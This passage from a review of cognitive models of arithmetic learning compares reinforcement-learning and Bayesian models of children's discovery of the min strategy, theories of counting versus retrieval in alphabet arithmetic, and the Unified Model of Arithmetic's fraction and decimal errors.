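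The model also has to stop at 5. The sum strategy ends with five fingers up and "five" as the last number spoken, and the model is initially biased towards answering in that state. Counting straight through reaches the same state, so the model answers there without keeping track of how much of the second addend it has counted. Hansen and colleagues suggest that the equivalent in children is a feeling that the number is right, as recognising an answer is easier than recalling it.

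To move on to min, the model has to recall the fingers for one addend instead of counting them, and deal with the larger addend first. Dealing with the larger addend first increases the strategy's value because the reward comes sooner. With the same invented values, counting on from 3 takes two counts and is worth .81, while counting on from 2 takes three counts and is worth .73.

### How well the model matches children

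Hansen and colleagues ran the model 100 times, with 210 problems per run. The first 70 stood in for the children's pretest. The model discovered the min strategy at about the same point as the children did, while its use of the sum strategy fell. The researchers could compare only the general pattern because Siegler no longer had the detailed raw data.

The model gave wrong answers on 13.4% of trials, compared with 15% for Siegler and Jenkins's children. However, many of the children's problems had sums above 5, so the model might make more mistakes than children on the same problems. Hansen and colleagues also report that the model never counted one addend twice, but they classified only the most common action sequences that led to errors, which covered a little over half of the errors. Most of the classified errors were wrong answers from memory. In the rest, the model counted past the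 correct answer.

Siegler and Jenkins had also noticed children counting too far, but did not report how often. If the model is right, this mistake should be typical of children who have just begun to use the shortcut sum, while their habit of counting is still stronger than their recognition of the answer.

The model's restriction to sums up to 5 is a serious limit. Jones and VanLehn list the problems on which Siegler and Jenkins's children first used min: 2+5, 4+1, 3+1, 1+24, 5+2 and 4+3. Only 4+1 and 3+1 are within the model's range. A four-year-old may well recognise 5 as the answer to 2+3, but is unlikely to recognise 25 as the answer to 2+23. To solve problems like 2+23, a child has to keep track of the smaller addend, and the children who knew min used it most on these problems.

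The same point suggests a test of the model's explanation of the shortcut sum. In SCADS, children who use this strategy keep track of the second addend while they count the total. They might instead rely on recognition to know where to stop. Both explanations predict more errors when the second addend is large, the first because keeping track becomes harder and the second because a longer count offers more chances to stop too soon. But on an unfamiliar problem such as 8+6, a child who relies on recognition should not know where to stop, while a child who keeps track should still be able to solve it.

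### Strategies as labels for sequences of actions

No strategy is stored anywhere in the model. It chooses one action at a time, and Hansen and colleagues looked at the sequence of actions on each trial to decide what to call it. On 2+3, four of the sequences look like this:

| Label | First addend dealt with | Rest of the solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | Counts out 2 | Counts out 3, then counts all the fingers |
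| Shortcut sum | Counts out 2 | Counts on: "3, 4, 5" |
| Retrieve larger, then sum | Recalls three fingers | Counts out 2, then counts all the fingers |
| Min | Recalls three fingers | Counts on: "4, 5" |

The four labels come from two separate choices: whether to count or recall the first set of fingers, and whether to start again or count on. A model that learns each choice separately will sometimes produce combinations that nobody has named.

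One of these was the third sequence in the table, which Hansen and colleagues had not planned. It appeared on 13% of trials and was important for discovering min. Recalling the larger addend saves more counting than recalling the smaller one, so the model learned to put the larger addend first while otherwise still using the sum strategy. It could then reach min without first going through a stage of counting on from whichever addend came first, which Neches's simulation had to do.

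Nobody seems to have reported this sequence in children. It may have escaped notice because Siegler and Jenkins classified a trial as the sum strategy if the child put up fingers for each addend and then counted them all, whether or not they had counted the first set while raising it. Hansen and colleagues therefore added these trials to the model's sum trials when comparing it with children. Video of children who raise three fingers at once and then count everything would support the model. Such evidence would also mean that a strategy's frequency in a repertoire depends partly on which differences the observer chose to record.

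Siegler had reached a similar view through his modelling, when SCADS* reduced five apparent strategies to two. But SCADS* still stores two complete strategies and chooses between them, whereas Hansen and colleagues' model stores no complete strategies.

Children appear to learn something more general than a separate action for each problem. After the challenge problems, the children in Siegler and Jenkins's study used min more often on ordinary problems too. The model could not generalise in this way because it learns what to do on each problem in a separate table. Only the routines for counting out a number are shared, so learning to raise three fingers at once on 3+1 helps on 3+2, but learning to count on does not. Hansen and colleagues propose replacing the tables with a neural network that handles all the problems. Such a network might transfer counting on from one problem to another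 without storing min as a unit, so the children's behaviour does not show whether they represent whole strategies.

#### Learned values as a substitute for the filter

Hansen and colleagues suggest that the critic could also explain the puppet experiment. A child who watches a puppet add could judge each step by the reward they have learned to expect from the resulting state. On 2+3, min ends with "five", which has led to success before, while counting the first addend twice ends with "four", which has not. The child would prefer min without having a rule about representing both addends.

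They did not simulate this, and it would explain less than the filter does. A child who judged only by where the puppet ended up would recognise a correct answer, not a sound method. Researchers could test which of these children recognise by having the puppet use min but miscount. A child with a goal sketch should still prefer min to counting one addend twice, while a child who relied on the value of the final state would have little reason to prefer either.

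### Strategies as short programs

Giles and colleagues make two further objections to models in which children edit their own strategies: children often have little insight into how they add, and it is unclear why a system that can edit its strategies should need more practice to improve them. The second objection does not really apply to SCADS, which can examine its strategies only when practice has freed enough attention. Their alternative is still interesting because much of its explanation lies outside the child, in what the teacher demonstrates.

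Their model builds strategies from three functions that children can already perform. *Count* starts at a number and goes up a given number of times, *compare* finds the larger of two numbers, and *if-else* does one thing if a condition is true and another if it is not. These functions can be combined without limit, so the model has infinitely many possible strategies, most of them useless. The four that matter are as follows:

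| Strategy | Program for a+b | Functions | Counts on 2+4 | Counts on 4+2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | Count a from 0, count b from 0, count everything from 0 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| Shortcut sum | Count a from 0, then count b more | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Count-from | Start at a and count b more | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Min | If a is larger, start at a and count b more; otherwise start at b and count a more | 4 | 2 | 2 |

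The model learns by Bayes' rule:

P(strategy | data) ∝ P(strategy) × P(data | strategy)

The first term on the right, the *prior*, is the strategy's probability before any evidence. It is the product of the probabilities of all the parts of the program, so it favours short programs. The second term, the *likelihood*, measures how well the strategy does on the problems the child has met. It falls with every unit of error in the answer and every second the strategy takes. Counting is the main source of errors and delay, so strategies with fewer counts have a higher likelihood.

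#### The wrong order without a teacher

Giles and colleagues first ran the model without teaching. It began with count-from, the simplest program, and then moved to min, which is more complicated but faster. It skipped the sum and shortcut-sum strategies that children start with.

An example with penalty points shows why. Adding points is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, and the strategy with the fewest points is the most probable. Suppose each function in a program adds 1 point and each count on a practice problem adds 1 more, half the problems are 2+4 and half are 4+2, and all the answers are right. Before any practice, count-from has 1 point, the shortcut sum 2, the sum strategy 3 and min 4. After ten problems, min has 24, count-from 31, the shortcut sum 62 and the sum strategy 123. The sum strategy is neither the simplest nor the fastest, so a learner that selects strategies only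 for simplicity and performance has no reason to use it.

#### The right order with one

Giles and colleagues then added a teaching phase, in which the learner tries to work out what a teacher using the sum strategy is doing. In this first phase, the likelihood rewards strategies that give correct answers in about the same time as the teacher. The likelihood rewards speed only in the second phase. The evidence from the first phase still counts, so the learner prefers strategies that are fast but not too different from the teacher's.

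To add this to the example, suppose that a strategy also loses points equal to the square of the difference between its number of counts and the teacher's, averaged over the two problems. That costs the sum strategy nothing, the shortcut sum 36 points, count-from 82 and min 100. The totals are now:

| Practice problems | Sum | Shortcut sum | Count-from | Min | Most probable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
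| 0 | 3 | 38 | 83 | 104 | Sum |
| 10 | 123 | 98 | 113 | 124 | Shortcut sum |
| 20 | 243 | 158 | 143 | 144 | Count-from |
| 30 | 363 | 218 | 173 | 164 | Min |

Giles and colleagues' model goes through the same four strategies in the same order. They based its practice problems on Siegler and Jenkins's study, with 60 easy problems followed by a mixture of 67% easy problems, 26% problems with addends up to 10 and 7% challenge problems such as 3+22. The model reached count-from at the end of the easy problems and min during the mixture. Min has a large advantage when the addends are far apart. On 3+22, count-from takes 22 counts and min takes 3, which would be a difference of 19 points in the example.

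According to *A rational cascade from teaching explains strategy discovery in development*, which presents the same model, the order of strategies does not depend on whether the second phase rewards speed, accuracy or both. This is unsurprising, since speed and accuracy both depend on the number of counts. How the model measures similarity to the teacher may matter more. If the penalty in the example were proportional to the difference in counts instead of its square, the shortcut sum would never be the most probable strategy, and the learner would go straight from sum to count-from.

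#### What excludes the invalid strategies

The strategy "start at a and count a more" is as short a program as count-from, so the preference for simplicity does not exclude it. It gives the right answer to 3+3, but it gives 4 for 2+4 and 8 for 4+2, and the likelihood penalises it for both errors. Feedback on the correct answers therefore rules out invalid strategies without a separate filter. This is also true of Jones and VanLehn's GIPS, but GIPS has to attempt a bad step first. Giles and colleagues' learner can compare a possible strategy with answers it has already seen, which would explain why observers never see children try the invalid ones.

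The model calculates what an ideal learner would conclude from the evidence. This requires a lot of computation, and the model does not describe how a child could search an infinite set of programs. It also has no retrieval, so it cannot show how remembered answers gradually replace counting.

Its third stage is doubtful too. Giles and colleagues present count-from as a regular step between the shortcut sum and min, and credit the sequence to Siegler and Jenkins. But only one child in Siegler and Jenkins's study used count-from, after discovering min, and Jones and VanLehn had already cited the strategy's rarity as an objection to Neches's simulation. Some uses of count-from may have gone unnoticed, because it looks identical to min on problems such as 5+2. But the two strategies look different on 2+5, so children passing through a count-from stage should have shown it there.

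### Action biases and a curriculum

Hansen and colleagues set the model's starting inclinations to follow the sum strategy on all ten problems. They also built in the five actions, the preference for counting and the penalty for taking time. The counting preference replaces the filter and is easier to justify than the filter, because children are known to learn to count before they learn to add. But the starting inclinations also specify the state in which the model should answer each problem, and the shortcut sum strategy depends on that information.

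Giles and colleagues' learner infers the sum strategy from the teacher's answers and times. They built in the three functions, the preference for short programs, the two successive goals and the sequence of problems. Min adds little more than compare and if-else to count-from, so the choice of functions makes min easier to discover. Their defence is that Siegler and Jenkins had confirmed that the children could do all these things separately.

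Both models thus explain the discovery of min partly by what adults had taught the children. Giles and colleagues' model makes the more testable claim. A child who can count and compare numbers, but has never been shown how to add, should begin by counting on from one addend and skip the sum strategy. If such children instead began by counting out both addends, the teacher's demonstration could not be why other children start that way.

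## Counting or recalling: rival mechanisms behind the same practice curve

Siegler and Shrager's simulation and Lebiere's ACT-R model both explain why people get faster at arithmetic by a shift from counting to retrieval, as practice builds up memories of the answers. But several other mechanisms predict much the same curve of falling solution times, and in one of them people never stop counting. These mechanisms are hard to test against each other on children's arithmetic because nobody knows exactly how often a given child has seen a problem such as 4+3.

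Psychologists therefore use *alphabet arithmetic*, in which people add numbers to letters. C+3 is F, because F comes three letters after C. Adults know the alphabet but have not memorised such sums, so they have to count at first. The experimenter controls all their later practice. In a 1991 study, Logan and Klapp had eight adults judge whether equations such as C+3=F were true. The adults did this in 12 daily sessions, with addends from 2 to 5. In the first session, each extra letter added 486 milliseconds (ms) to their response time. By the twelfth, this figure, the *slope*, had fallen to 45 ms. Logan and Klapp concluded that the participants were now remembering the answers, since 45 ms seemed too short to step from one letter to the next.

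### A race between counting and memory

Logan's *instance theory* of 1988 explains the change as a race. Each time people solve a problem, they store a separate memory of it, an *instance*. When the problem comes back, counting and all the stored instances start at once, and whichever finishes first supplies the answer. Rickard (1997), in *Bending the Power Law*, lists the assumptions that turn this idea into a quantitative model. All instances have the same distribution of finishing times, counting has its own, and neither distribution changes with practice, which only adds instances. The fastest of 20 instances is likely to finish sooner than a single instance would.

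For example, suppose counting takes 1 second plus half a second per letter, or 2 seconds for A+2 and 3.5 seconds for A+5, and recalling an instance is equally likely to take any time between 0.5 and 10.5 seconds. A single instance then has a 15% chance of being faster than counting on A+2 and a 30% chance on A+5. With n instances, the chance that at least one is faster than counting is 1 − .85ⁿ on A+2 and 1 − .70ⁿ on A+5.

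| Stored instances | A+2: memory wins | A+2: average time | A+5: memory wins | A+5: average time | Slope per letter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 2,000 ms | 0% | 3,500 ms | 500 ms |
| 5 | 56% | 1,538 ms | 83% | 1,971 ms | 144 ms |
| 10 | 80% | 1,257 ms | 97% | 1,391 ms | 45 ms |
| 20 | 96% | 961 ms | Over 99% | 976 ms | 5 ms |

After ten trials the slope is down to 45 ms, although counting is no faster than it was at the start. Memory also takes over sooner on A+5, because counting is slower there and memory can more easily finish first. The model always runs both strategies and has no mechanism for choosing between them.

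### One strategy at a time

Rickard agrees that memory replaces counting but doubts that people can do both at once. Each step of a calculation is also a retrieval from memory, such as recalling which letter comes after D, and he assumes that people can complete only one retrieval at a time. In his *component power laws* theory, each trial therefore starts with a competition between the first step of the calculation and direct recall of the answer, and the winner suppresses the other. The connections for both strategies get stronger when calculation wins, but only those for recall do when recall wins. Recall starts out weak but eventually wins regularly.

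The two theories differ in what they predict about the *power law of practice*, which psychologists have found in tasks from rolling cigars to proving theorems:

T = a + b(N + p)⁻ᶜ

T is the time a task takes after N practice trials, a is the time it would take after unlimited practice, b is the time that practice can save, p is the person's prior experience in trials, and c sets how fast they improve. Logan showed that in his race model, the average time and the standard deviation (how much the times vary) should follow curves of this form with the same c. Rickard's theory predicts this curve for calculation and for recall separately, but not for all trials together, because the mix of the two changes with practice.

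The standard deviation of response times is especially useful for distinguishing Rickard's theory from Logan's. Suppose calculation takes 3 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and recall takes 1 second, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If a person uses each on half of the trials, the standard deviation of all their times is about 1 second. On Rickard's theory, times can therefore become more variable halfway through practice and then less variable, while on Logan's race theory their standard deviation falls steadily.

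Rickard tested this with invented operations. In one, 4 # 17 means subtracting 4 from 17, adding 1 and adding the result to 17, which gives 31. By about the 60th time they saw a problem, participants had switched completely to answering from memory. The averages and standard deviations followed a power law within each strategy, but not overall.

Rickard found a similar departure in Logan's 1988 alphabet data. Participants were slower than the fitted curve in the middle of practice and faster towards the end, most clearly with addends of 4 and 5. Logan had noticed this, and said that no existing theory predicted it and that some participants had used special memory tricks for the addend 5. Rickard's theory does predict it, so Logan's only remaining defence is the memory tricks.

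### A feeling of knowing

People might also choose between calculating and recalling before they retrieve anything. Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997), in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate*, argue that people make this choice by a quick *feeling of knowing*, which depends on how familiar the problem looks. Reder and Ritter (1992) had found that people who had practised a problem were just as likely to think they knew the answer when its operator was changed, for instance from multiplication to addition. But those people might have been retrieving the old answer, which was now wrong.

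To rule this out, Schunn and colleagues made some problems familiar without letting people learn the answers. They gave 25 students multiplication problems and problems with an invented operation, and 850 ms to press a button for "retrieve" or "calculate". On some problems, the screen usually went blank straight after the choice, so students answered only two out of every seven times. One such problem might appear 28 times and be answered eight times, while an ordinary problem might appear 14 times and be answered every time. Students should choose retrieval more often for the ordinary problem if they went by the strength of the answer, but more often for the problem shown 28 times if they went by familiarity. Their choices followed familiarity, and in a second experiment they did so even when the students had seen the problems a day earlier.

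This result is hard to reconcile with Lebiere's model and Siegler and Shrager's simulation, which both try retrieval first. It is less clear that people make such a decision when nobody asks them to. The students had to press a button, and a fast, correct retrieval earned 50 points, compared with 5 for a calculation, which encouraged them to gamble on retrieval. However, Schunn and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Reder in which people took as long to answer a question directly as to report a strategy and then answer. If the experiment had introduced the decision, reporting a strategy first should have taken longer.

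### Counting that gets faster

All of these accounts assume that memory eventually replaces counting. Barrouillet, Thevenot and Uittenhove dispute this. In their *automated-counting* theory, practice speeds up each step of a count until people add very small numbers too quickly to notice that they are counting.

The dispute goes back to a calculation by Groen and Parkman in 1972. Six-year-olds take about 400 ms longer for each unit of the smaller number in an addition, and adults about 20 ms longer. Groen and Parkman thought 20 ms was too short for a step of counting. They proposed that adults recall the answer on 95% of trials and count at a child's speed on the other 5%. This mixture gives the adult slope, because 5% of 400 ms is 20 ms, but counting very fast on every trial would give the same slope.

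Uittenhove and colleagues found that adults' addition times rise by roughly 45 ms per step when both numbers are between 1 and 4, but not on sums from 7 to 10 where one number is above 4. They think adults count on the smaller problems and retrieve the answers to the larger ones. In 2012, Fayol and Thevenot found that people add faster if they see the plus sign 150 ms before the numbers, but seeing the multiplication sign early does not speed up multiplication. This suggests that a plus sign triggers a procedure, though it doesn't show that the procedure is counting.

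#### The training experiments

Thevenot, Dewi and colleagues (2020) re-examined Logan and Klapp's results in *Scrutinizing Patterns of Solution Times in Alphabet-arithmetic Tasks Favors Counting over Retrieval*. By the end of Logan and Klapp's study, participants were solving problems with the addend 5 faster than those with the addend 4, which lowered the slope. Without the addend 5, the final slope is about 125 ms per letter, roughly the speed at which people recite the alphabet. Logan and Klapp attributed the fast times to participants who deliberately memorised the +5 problems, presumably because counting five letters is tedious.

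Thevenot and colleagues then ran two longer or harder versions of the experiment. In the first, 19 students practised 40 problems for 25 sessions and saw each problem 300 times, about twice as often as in 1991. In the second, 24 students practised for 12 sessions with addends from 2 to 6. The researchers excluded three students whose slopes were flat almost from the start and who had evidently never counted. In *A Computational Model of Counting along a Mental Line* (Chouteau, Mazens and colleagues, 2021), another 19 students learned an artificial alphabet beginning X G R Q D F and added numbers to its letters for 15 sessions.

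| Study | People | Sessions | First slope | Last slope | Last slope without the largest addend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logan and Klapp | 8 | 12 | 486 ms | 45 ms | About 125 ms |
| Thevenot and colleagues, addends 2–5 | 19 | 25 | 472 ms | 108 ms | 217 ms |
| Thevenot and colleagues, addends 2–6 | 21 | 12 | 441 ms | 163 ms | 236 ms |
| Chouteau and colleagues, artificial alphabet | 19 | 15 | 760 ms | 82 ms | Not given |

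In the version with addends up to 6, the drop in times moved from +5 to +6, so people treat the largest addend in the set differently, whatever its size. This is partly because the extreme problems stand out. For instance, J+5=O is easier to recognise because it is the only true equation in its set with the answer O. But the drop remained when the researchers removed that problem.

The averages also hid large differences between people. In the 25-session experiment, six students began to solve +5 problems faster than +4 problems and consistently did so from then on, and three of them later began to solve +4 problems faster than +3 problems. These students seem to have memorised the problems from the largest downwards. Six others never showed such a drop in solution time, and after 300 presentations of each problem their times still rose by 265 ms per letter. The remaining seven were inconsistent.

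These experiments make it hard to argue that everyone stops counting after 12 sessions, but they do not show that most people still count on every trial. A participant in the second experiment who counted at the original speed of 487 ms per letter (the first-session slope without +6), but on only 48% of trials, would have the same slope of about 236 ms. Thevenot and colleagues accept that participants may have mixed the two strategies, and that Logan's race could produce the early memorising of large problems. Counting had not become automatic either, since each step still took about five times as long as the 45 ms they attribute to skilled adults. They suppose that automatic counting needs years of practice.

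#### A test that failed and some that conflict

In 1999 Zbrodoff proposed a way to detect counting without relying on slopes. A person who checks A+5=E by counting reaches E after four letters and could reject the equation then, but has to count further to reject A+5=G. On the first day of Zbrodoff's longest experiment, participants rejected answers that came too early in the alphabet 401 ms faster than answers that came too late. By day 13 the difference had disappeared, and Zbrodoff concluded that participants had switched from counting to retrieval.

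Dewi, Bagnoud and Thevenot (2021), in *Automatization through Practice*, point out that people who stop counting at the proposed letter should reject A+5=E faster than they accept A+5=F. On the first day of Zbrodoff's experiment, they rejected it more slowly. The whole speed advantage came from answers two letters too early, such as A+5=D, which people can reject without counting because D is obviously too close to A. Dewi and colleagues found no early stopping in their own training experiment with 19 adults. The disappearance of the effect is evidence of retrieval only if the effect was evidence of counting to begin with.

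Studies of children disagree too. Poletti, Díaz-Barriga Yáñez and colleagues (2023), in *The development of simple addition problem solving in children*, concluded that whether children rely on automated counting or on memory depends on their expertise and the size of the problem. Andras and Macizo (2026), in *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old children*, found that both first and sixth graders took longer on larger problems throughout the range of small additions, apart from ties such as 3+3. In one version of the automated counting theory, skilled people count to solve the very smallest problems and retrieve the answers to slightly larger ones, so solution times should show a break between the two. Andras and Macizo found no such break and favour retrieval. Their result counts against this version of the theory, though a child who used counting for all small problems would not show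 a break either.

### Choosing by expected duration

Chouteau and colleagues built the automated-counting theory into a simulation called AutoCoP, which has no retrieval of answers at all. It records how often a person has moved from each letter to the next, and the time for that step is

step time = 20 + 740e^(−u/72) ms

where u is the number of times the person has already made the step. A new step takes 760 ms. After 72 uses it takes 292 ms, after 144 uses 120 ms, and after 288 uses 34 ms. The minimum of 20 ms comes from Groen and Parkman's adults, and the researchers fitted the other two numbers to the data from the artificial alphabet.

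*A Computational Model of Basic Addition Solving* (Chouteau, Mazens, Thevenot and Lemaire, *Cognitive Science*, April 2026) combines faster counting with retrieval. With practice, counting along the sequence speeds up and associations between problems and answers grow stronger. The model selects a strategy for each problem based on the expected time of each, so the choice depends on which process practice speeds up more. For example, if a counting step takes 250 ms and retrieval takes 900 ms, the model should count on C+2, which takes 500 ms, and retrieve on C+5, where counting would take 1,250 ms. If more practice cut each step to 125 ms and left retrieval unchanged, counting would take 625 ms on C+5 and become the faster strategy there too.

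The first simulation used data from adults who practised alphabet arithmetic for three weeks. It reproduced the finding that people memorise larger problems earlier than smaller ones. Siegler and Shrager's simulation and Lebiere's predict the opposite order for school arithmetic, where small problems come up more often. Thevenot and colleagues argue that most retrieval models therefore need revision. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because every problem appears equally often in alphabet arithmetic, which removes the main advantage of the small ones. Still, Logan's race and the expected-duration rule both explain why large problems would be learned first under equal practice, while Siegler and Shrager's simulation and Lebiere's do not.

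The second simulation concerned the choice of starting letters. Some participants had trained on neighbouring letters (A, B, C) and others on every second letter (A, C, E). The second group relied more on retrieval, and so did the model, probably because spacing out the letters gives each counting step less practice. With eight starting letters and addends from 2 to 5, solving every problem once by counting takes 112 steps in either condition. Neighbouring letters involve only 12 different steps, such as A to B, so each is used about nine times. Every second letter involves 19, each used about six times. Counting therefore speeds up more slowly in the second condition, and retrieval is more often the quicker choice.

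Both simulations were still using counting and retrieval at the end of learning. The modellers supplied both strategies and the rule for choosing between them, but practice determined which problems were solved by each.

### Why more data on the curve would not help

If retrieval takes equally long for all addends, the slope in any of these experiments is a product:

slope = share of trials on which people count × time per step

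Logan and Klapp's final slope of 45 ms could come from counting steps of 486 ms on 9% of trials, from steps of 45 ms on every trial, or from anything in between. Training more people for longer would measure the slope more precisely, but it would not separate the time per step from the share of trials on which people count.

Siegler resolved a similar difficulty with the min model by asking people how they solved each problem, but this method works less well here. In a 1991 study by Compton and Logan, participants reported using retrieval more as training went on, especially with large addends. However, the automated-counting theory predicts that skilled people will mistake fast counting for remembering, so those reports are compatible with it.

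To distinguish these mechanisms, an experiment has to change one part of the process while leaving the others alone. Schunn and colleagues made problems familiar without strengthening their answers, which separates a choice based on the problem's familiarity from one that depends on the answer. Rickard's analysis of variability separates a race between counting and recall from a choice of one strategy at a time. Neither study shows whether the counting itself has sped up.

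Changing the starting letters comes closer, because it alters how much practice each step gets while each problem still appears equally often. A race model with constant counting speed gives no reason to expect the two groups to differ. But the change also affects memory. In the example with eight starting letters, the 32 problems share 11 answers when the letters are neighbours and 18 when they are not. With fewer problems per answer, people may confuse the facts less, which could also lead them to rely more on retrieval.

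A cleaner test would give people new problems made up of old steps. Someone who has trained on A, C and E has never seen B+3, but has often gone from B to C, from C to D and from D to E. They should solve B+3 quickly at the first attempt if practice has sped up the steps, but be nearly as slow as a beginner if it has only stored answers. Logan and Klapp tested their participants on new problems and found little benefit from the training, which they took as evidence for memory. However, those problems came from the other half of the alphabet, where most of the steps were also new, so AutoCoP would predict slow answers too. In ordinary arithmetic, researchers had found by 2016 that practice carried over to new problems only where a rule such as 0 + N = N covers them all, which is evidence against automated counting.

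## The Unified Model of Arithmetic: one mechanism for whole numbers, fractions and decimals

Every simulation described so far deals with whole numbers, mostly small ones. Older children also learn written procedures for fractions and decimals, and often use the wrong one. Many add numerators and denominators separately and write 3/5 + 1/4 = 4/9. The Unified Model of Arithmetic (UMA), which Braithwaite and Siegler presented in *A Unified Model of Arithmetic with Whole Numbers, Fractions, and Decimals* (2024), learns all three kinds of arithmetic from a single sequence of textbook problems. It extends FARRA, a 2017 model of fraction arithmetic that they built with a colleague. Like ACT-R models, UMA is a production system.

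### How UMA chooses and learns

Each procedure in UMA consists of several production rules. For each rule, UMA stores a weight for every feature of a problem, such as the operation, the kinds of number involved and whether two fractions have equal denominators. When several rules fit the current goal, UMA averages each rule's weights over the features of the problem. This average is the rule's activation, A, and UMA chooses with the probability

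P(rule) = e^(gA) ÷ sum of e^(gA) over all the rules that fit

The number g, *decision determinism*, sets how much UMA relies on past experience. If g is zero, UMA chooses at random.

After each problem, UMA receives feedback on whether its final answer was right. It then changes the weight between every rule it used and every feature of the problem, adding 1 after a right answer and 0.5 − d after a wrong one, where d, the *error discount*, is between 0 and 1. An error lowers these weights by 0.4 if d is 0.9 but raises them by 0.4 if d is 0.1, so a simulated pupil with a low d can keep strengthening a procedure that produces wrong answers.

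UMA has a separate memory for the answers to small additions and multiplications, which works much like the one in Siegler and Shrager's model. Each time UMA produces an answer, that answer's strength increases by 1 if it is right and by between 0 and .5 if it is wrong. The retrieval threshold varies from trial to trial with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, so UMA has a 50% chance of retrieving an answer after four correct solutions and an 84% chance after five. If retrieval fails, UMA adds by counting on and multiplies by repeated addition.

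### Errors from deleting part of a rule

Braithwaite and Siegler assume that most wrong procedures are correct ones with a part missing. *Overgeneralisation* deletes part of a production rule's IF condition, so UMA also applies the rule to problems where it is wrong. *Omission* deletes part of the rule's THEN action, so UMA skips a step. They call the resulting rules *mal-rules*.

The fraction error 4/5 × 3/5 = 12/5 comes from overgeneralisation:

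- **Correct rule:** IF the problem is to add or subtract two fractions, THEN give them a common denominator, carry out the operation on the numerators and keep the denominator.
- **Mal-rule:** IF the problem has two fractions, THEN do the same.

Because the fractions in 4/5 × 3/5 have the same denominator, UMA sometimes keeps the 5 and multiplies only the numerators, which gives 12/5 instead of 12/25. In a 2013 study by Siegler and Aryn Pyke, 37% of 120 children gave this answer, compared with 25% of UMA's simulated pupils.

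To multiply 2.4 by 1.2 correctly, a pupil ignores the decimal points at first and works out 24 × 2 = 48 and 24 × 1 = 24. The pupil writes the 24 one column to the left, where it counts as 240, and adds to get 288. Since the two original numbers have two decimal digits between them, the answer is 2.88. UMA may forget to shift the 24, which is an omission. It may also bring the decimal point straight down, as in addition, which is an overgeneralisation. Together, these possibilities give four answers:

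| | Shifts the 24 | Forgets to shift it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counts the decimal digits in both numbers | 2.88 | 0.72 |
| Brings the decimal point down | 28.8 | 7.2 |

Nobody wrote a rule for getting 7.2. It follows from combining two mal-rules, and 8% of children and 4% of simulated pupils gave it. (A third mal-rule, which puts the point after the first digit by default, can also turn 72 into 7.2. If the pupil has remembered the shift, the same mistake happens to give the right answer.)

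Braithwaite and Siegler wrote the individual mal-rules by hand, and their theory does not specify which parts of a rule can go missing. For example, UMA can convert the denominators of 3/5 + 1/4 to 20 but leave the numerators unchanged, and so answer 4/20. Braithwaite and Siegler think children would rarely convert only the numerators, because that would defeat the purpose of finding a common denominator. They suggest that something like a goal sketch may prevent such errors. SCADS had this kind of knowledge in its metacognitive filter, whereas in UMA the modellers applied it themselves when they decided which mal-rules to include.

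### Practice from a textbook

UMA practices on 3,222 problems from the *GO MATH!* textbooks for grades 1 to 6, in their original order. Of these, 2,510 are whole-number problems, 405 are fraction problems and 307 are decimal problems. Only six of the 151 fraction multiplications have equal denominators, and only one of the 66 decimal additions combines a decimal with a whole number.

An invented example shows how this can mislead a pupil. Suppose that practice has given two fraction procedures these weights:

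| Procedure | Multiplication | Two fractions | Unequal denominators | Equal denominators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct multiplication | 120 | 90 | 114 | 6 |
| Overgeneralised addition | 24 | 80 | 40 | 52 |

On 3/5 × 1/4, which has unequal denominators, the correct procedure has an activation of 108 and its competitor has 48. With g at .05, UMA chooses correctly 95% of the time. On 3/5 × 1/5, the activations are 72 and 52, and UMA chooses correctly only 73% of the time. Both problems require the same procedure, but the simulated pupil has learned to associate equal denominators with addition. With g at .01, the pupil would choose correctly 65% of the time on the first problem and 55% on the second, little better than guessing.

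Textbooks are a reasonable guide to the mix of problems children meet. In *Biased Problem Distributions in Assignments Parallel Those in Textbooks*, Tian, Leib and colleagues (2022) examined the fraction and decimal problems that 14 teachers assigned over a school year and found five of the six biases known from textbooks. The amount of practice in UMA is less realistic. The model solves about 540 problems a year, whereas Lebiere's simulation solved 4,000.

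Braithwaite and Siegler trained 1,000 simulated pupils on this sequence. The pupils differed only in g, d, average retrieval threshold and initial counting skill. The researchers chose ranges for these values that gave reasonable results in early trials, and used the same ranges in all four studies.

### Whole numbers

The first study tested the simulated pupils on single-digit addition and multiplication at the end of each grade. Accuracy rose from 92.5% in grade 1 to 98.3% in grade 6 for addition, and from 89.8% in grade 3 to 94.2% in grade 6 for multiplication, mainly because the pupils retrieved more answers from memory. As with children, most wrong sums were close to the right one, and 57% were off by 1. In multiplication, 59% of the errors were correct answers to a problem with one number changed, such as 45 (5×9) for 6×9.

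UMA's five most common errors on 6×9 were 45, 36, 72, 63 and 48. Three of these are among the five most common errors that Buwalda and colleagues found in children, whereas their rebuilt version of Lebiere's model did badly on this problem. UMA's errors come mainly from adding too few or too many times, or from retrieving answers it got that way earlier. Confusing neighbouring facts matters much less, because a fact that differs by one number contributes less than 1% of its strength.

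Larger problems were harder for UMA too. Each extra unit in the sum of the two numbers lowered accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points in addition and 0.6 in multiplication. In Lebiere's model, this effect comes from less practice on large problems, whereas in UMA it arises mainly because large problems take more steps, which create more chances for error.

Braithwaite and Siegler also looked for the types of schoolchildren that Siegler had described in 1988. They grouped the simulated first graders by whether their accuracy and use of retrieval were above or below average. "Good students", above average in both, made up 67%. "Not-so-good students", below average in both, made up 20%, and "perfectionists", who were accurate but retrieved less, made up 12%. The perfectionists had high retrieval thresholds, as Siegler's explanation suggests, but they also started with little counting skill.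 The not-so-good students had the same average threshold as the good students but did worse because they started with weaker counting skills and chose less consistently. A low retrieval threshold is therefore not the only possible explanation for such pupils.

### Fractions

The second study used the 16 problems from Siegler and Pyke's study of sixth and eighth graders. The simulated pupils got 52.6% right and the children 51.6%. UMA produced the children's most common wrong answer to every problem, and 72% of the children's errors were answers that UMA also gave. At least one child gave the same answer as UMA for 77.5% of UMA's errors. How often the children gave each wrong answer correlated .83 with how often UMA gave it.

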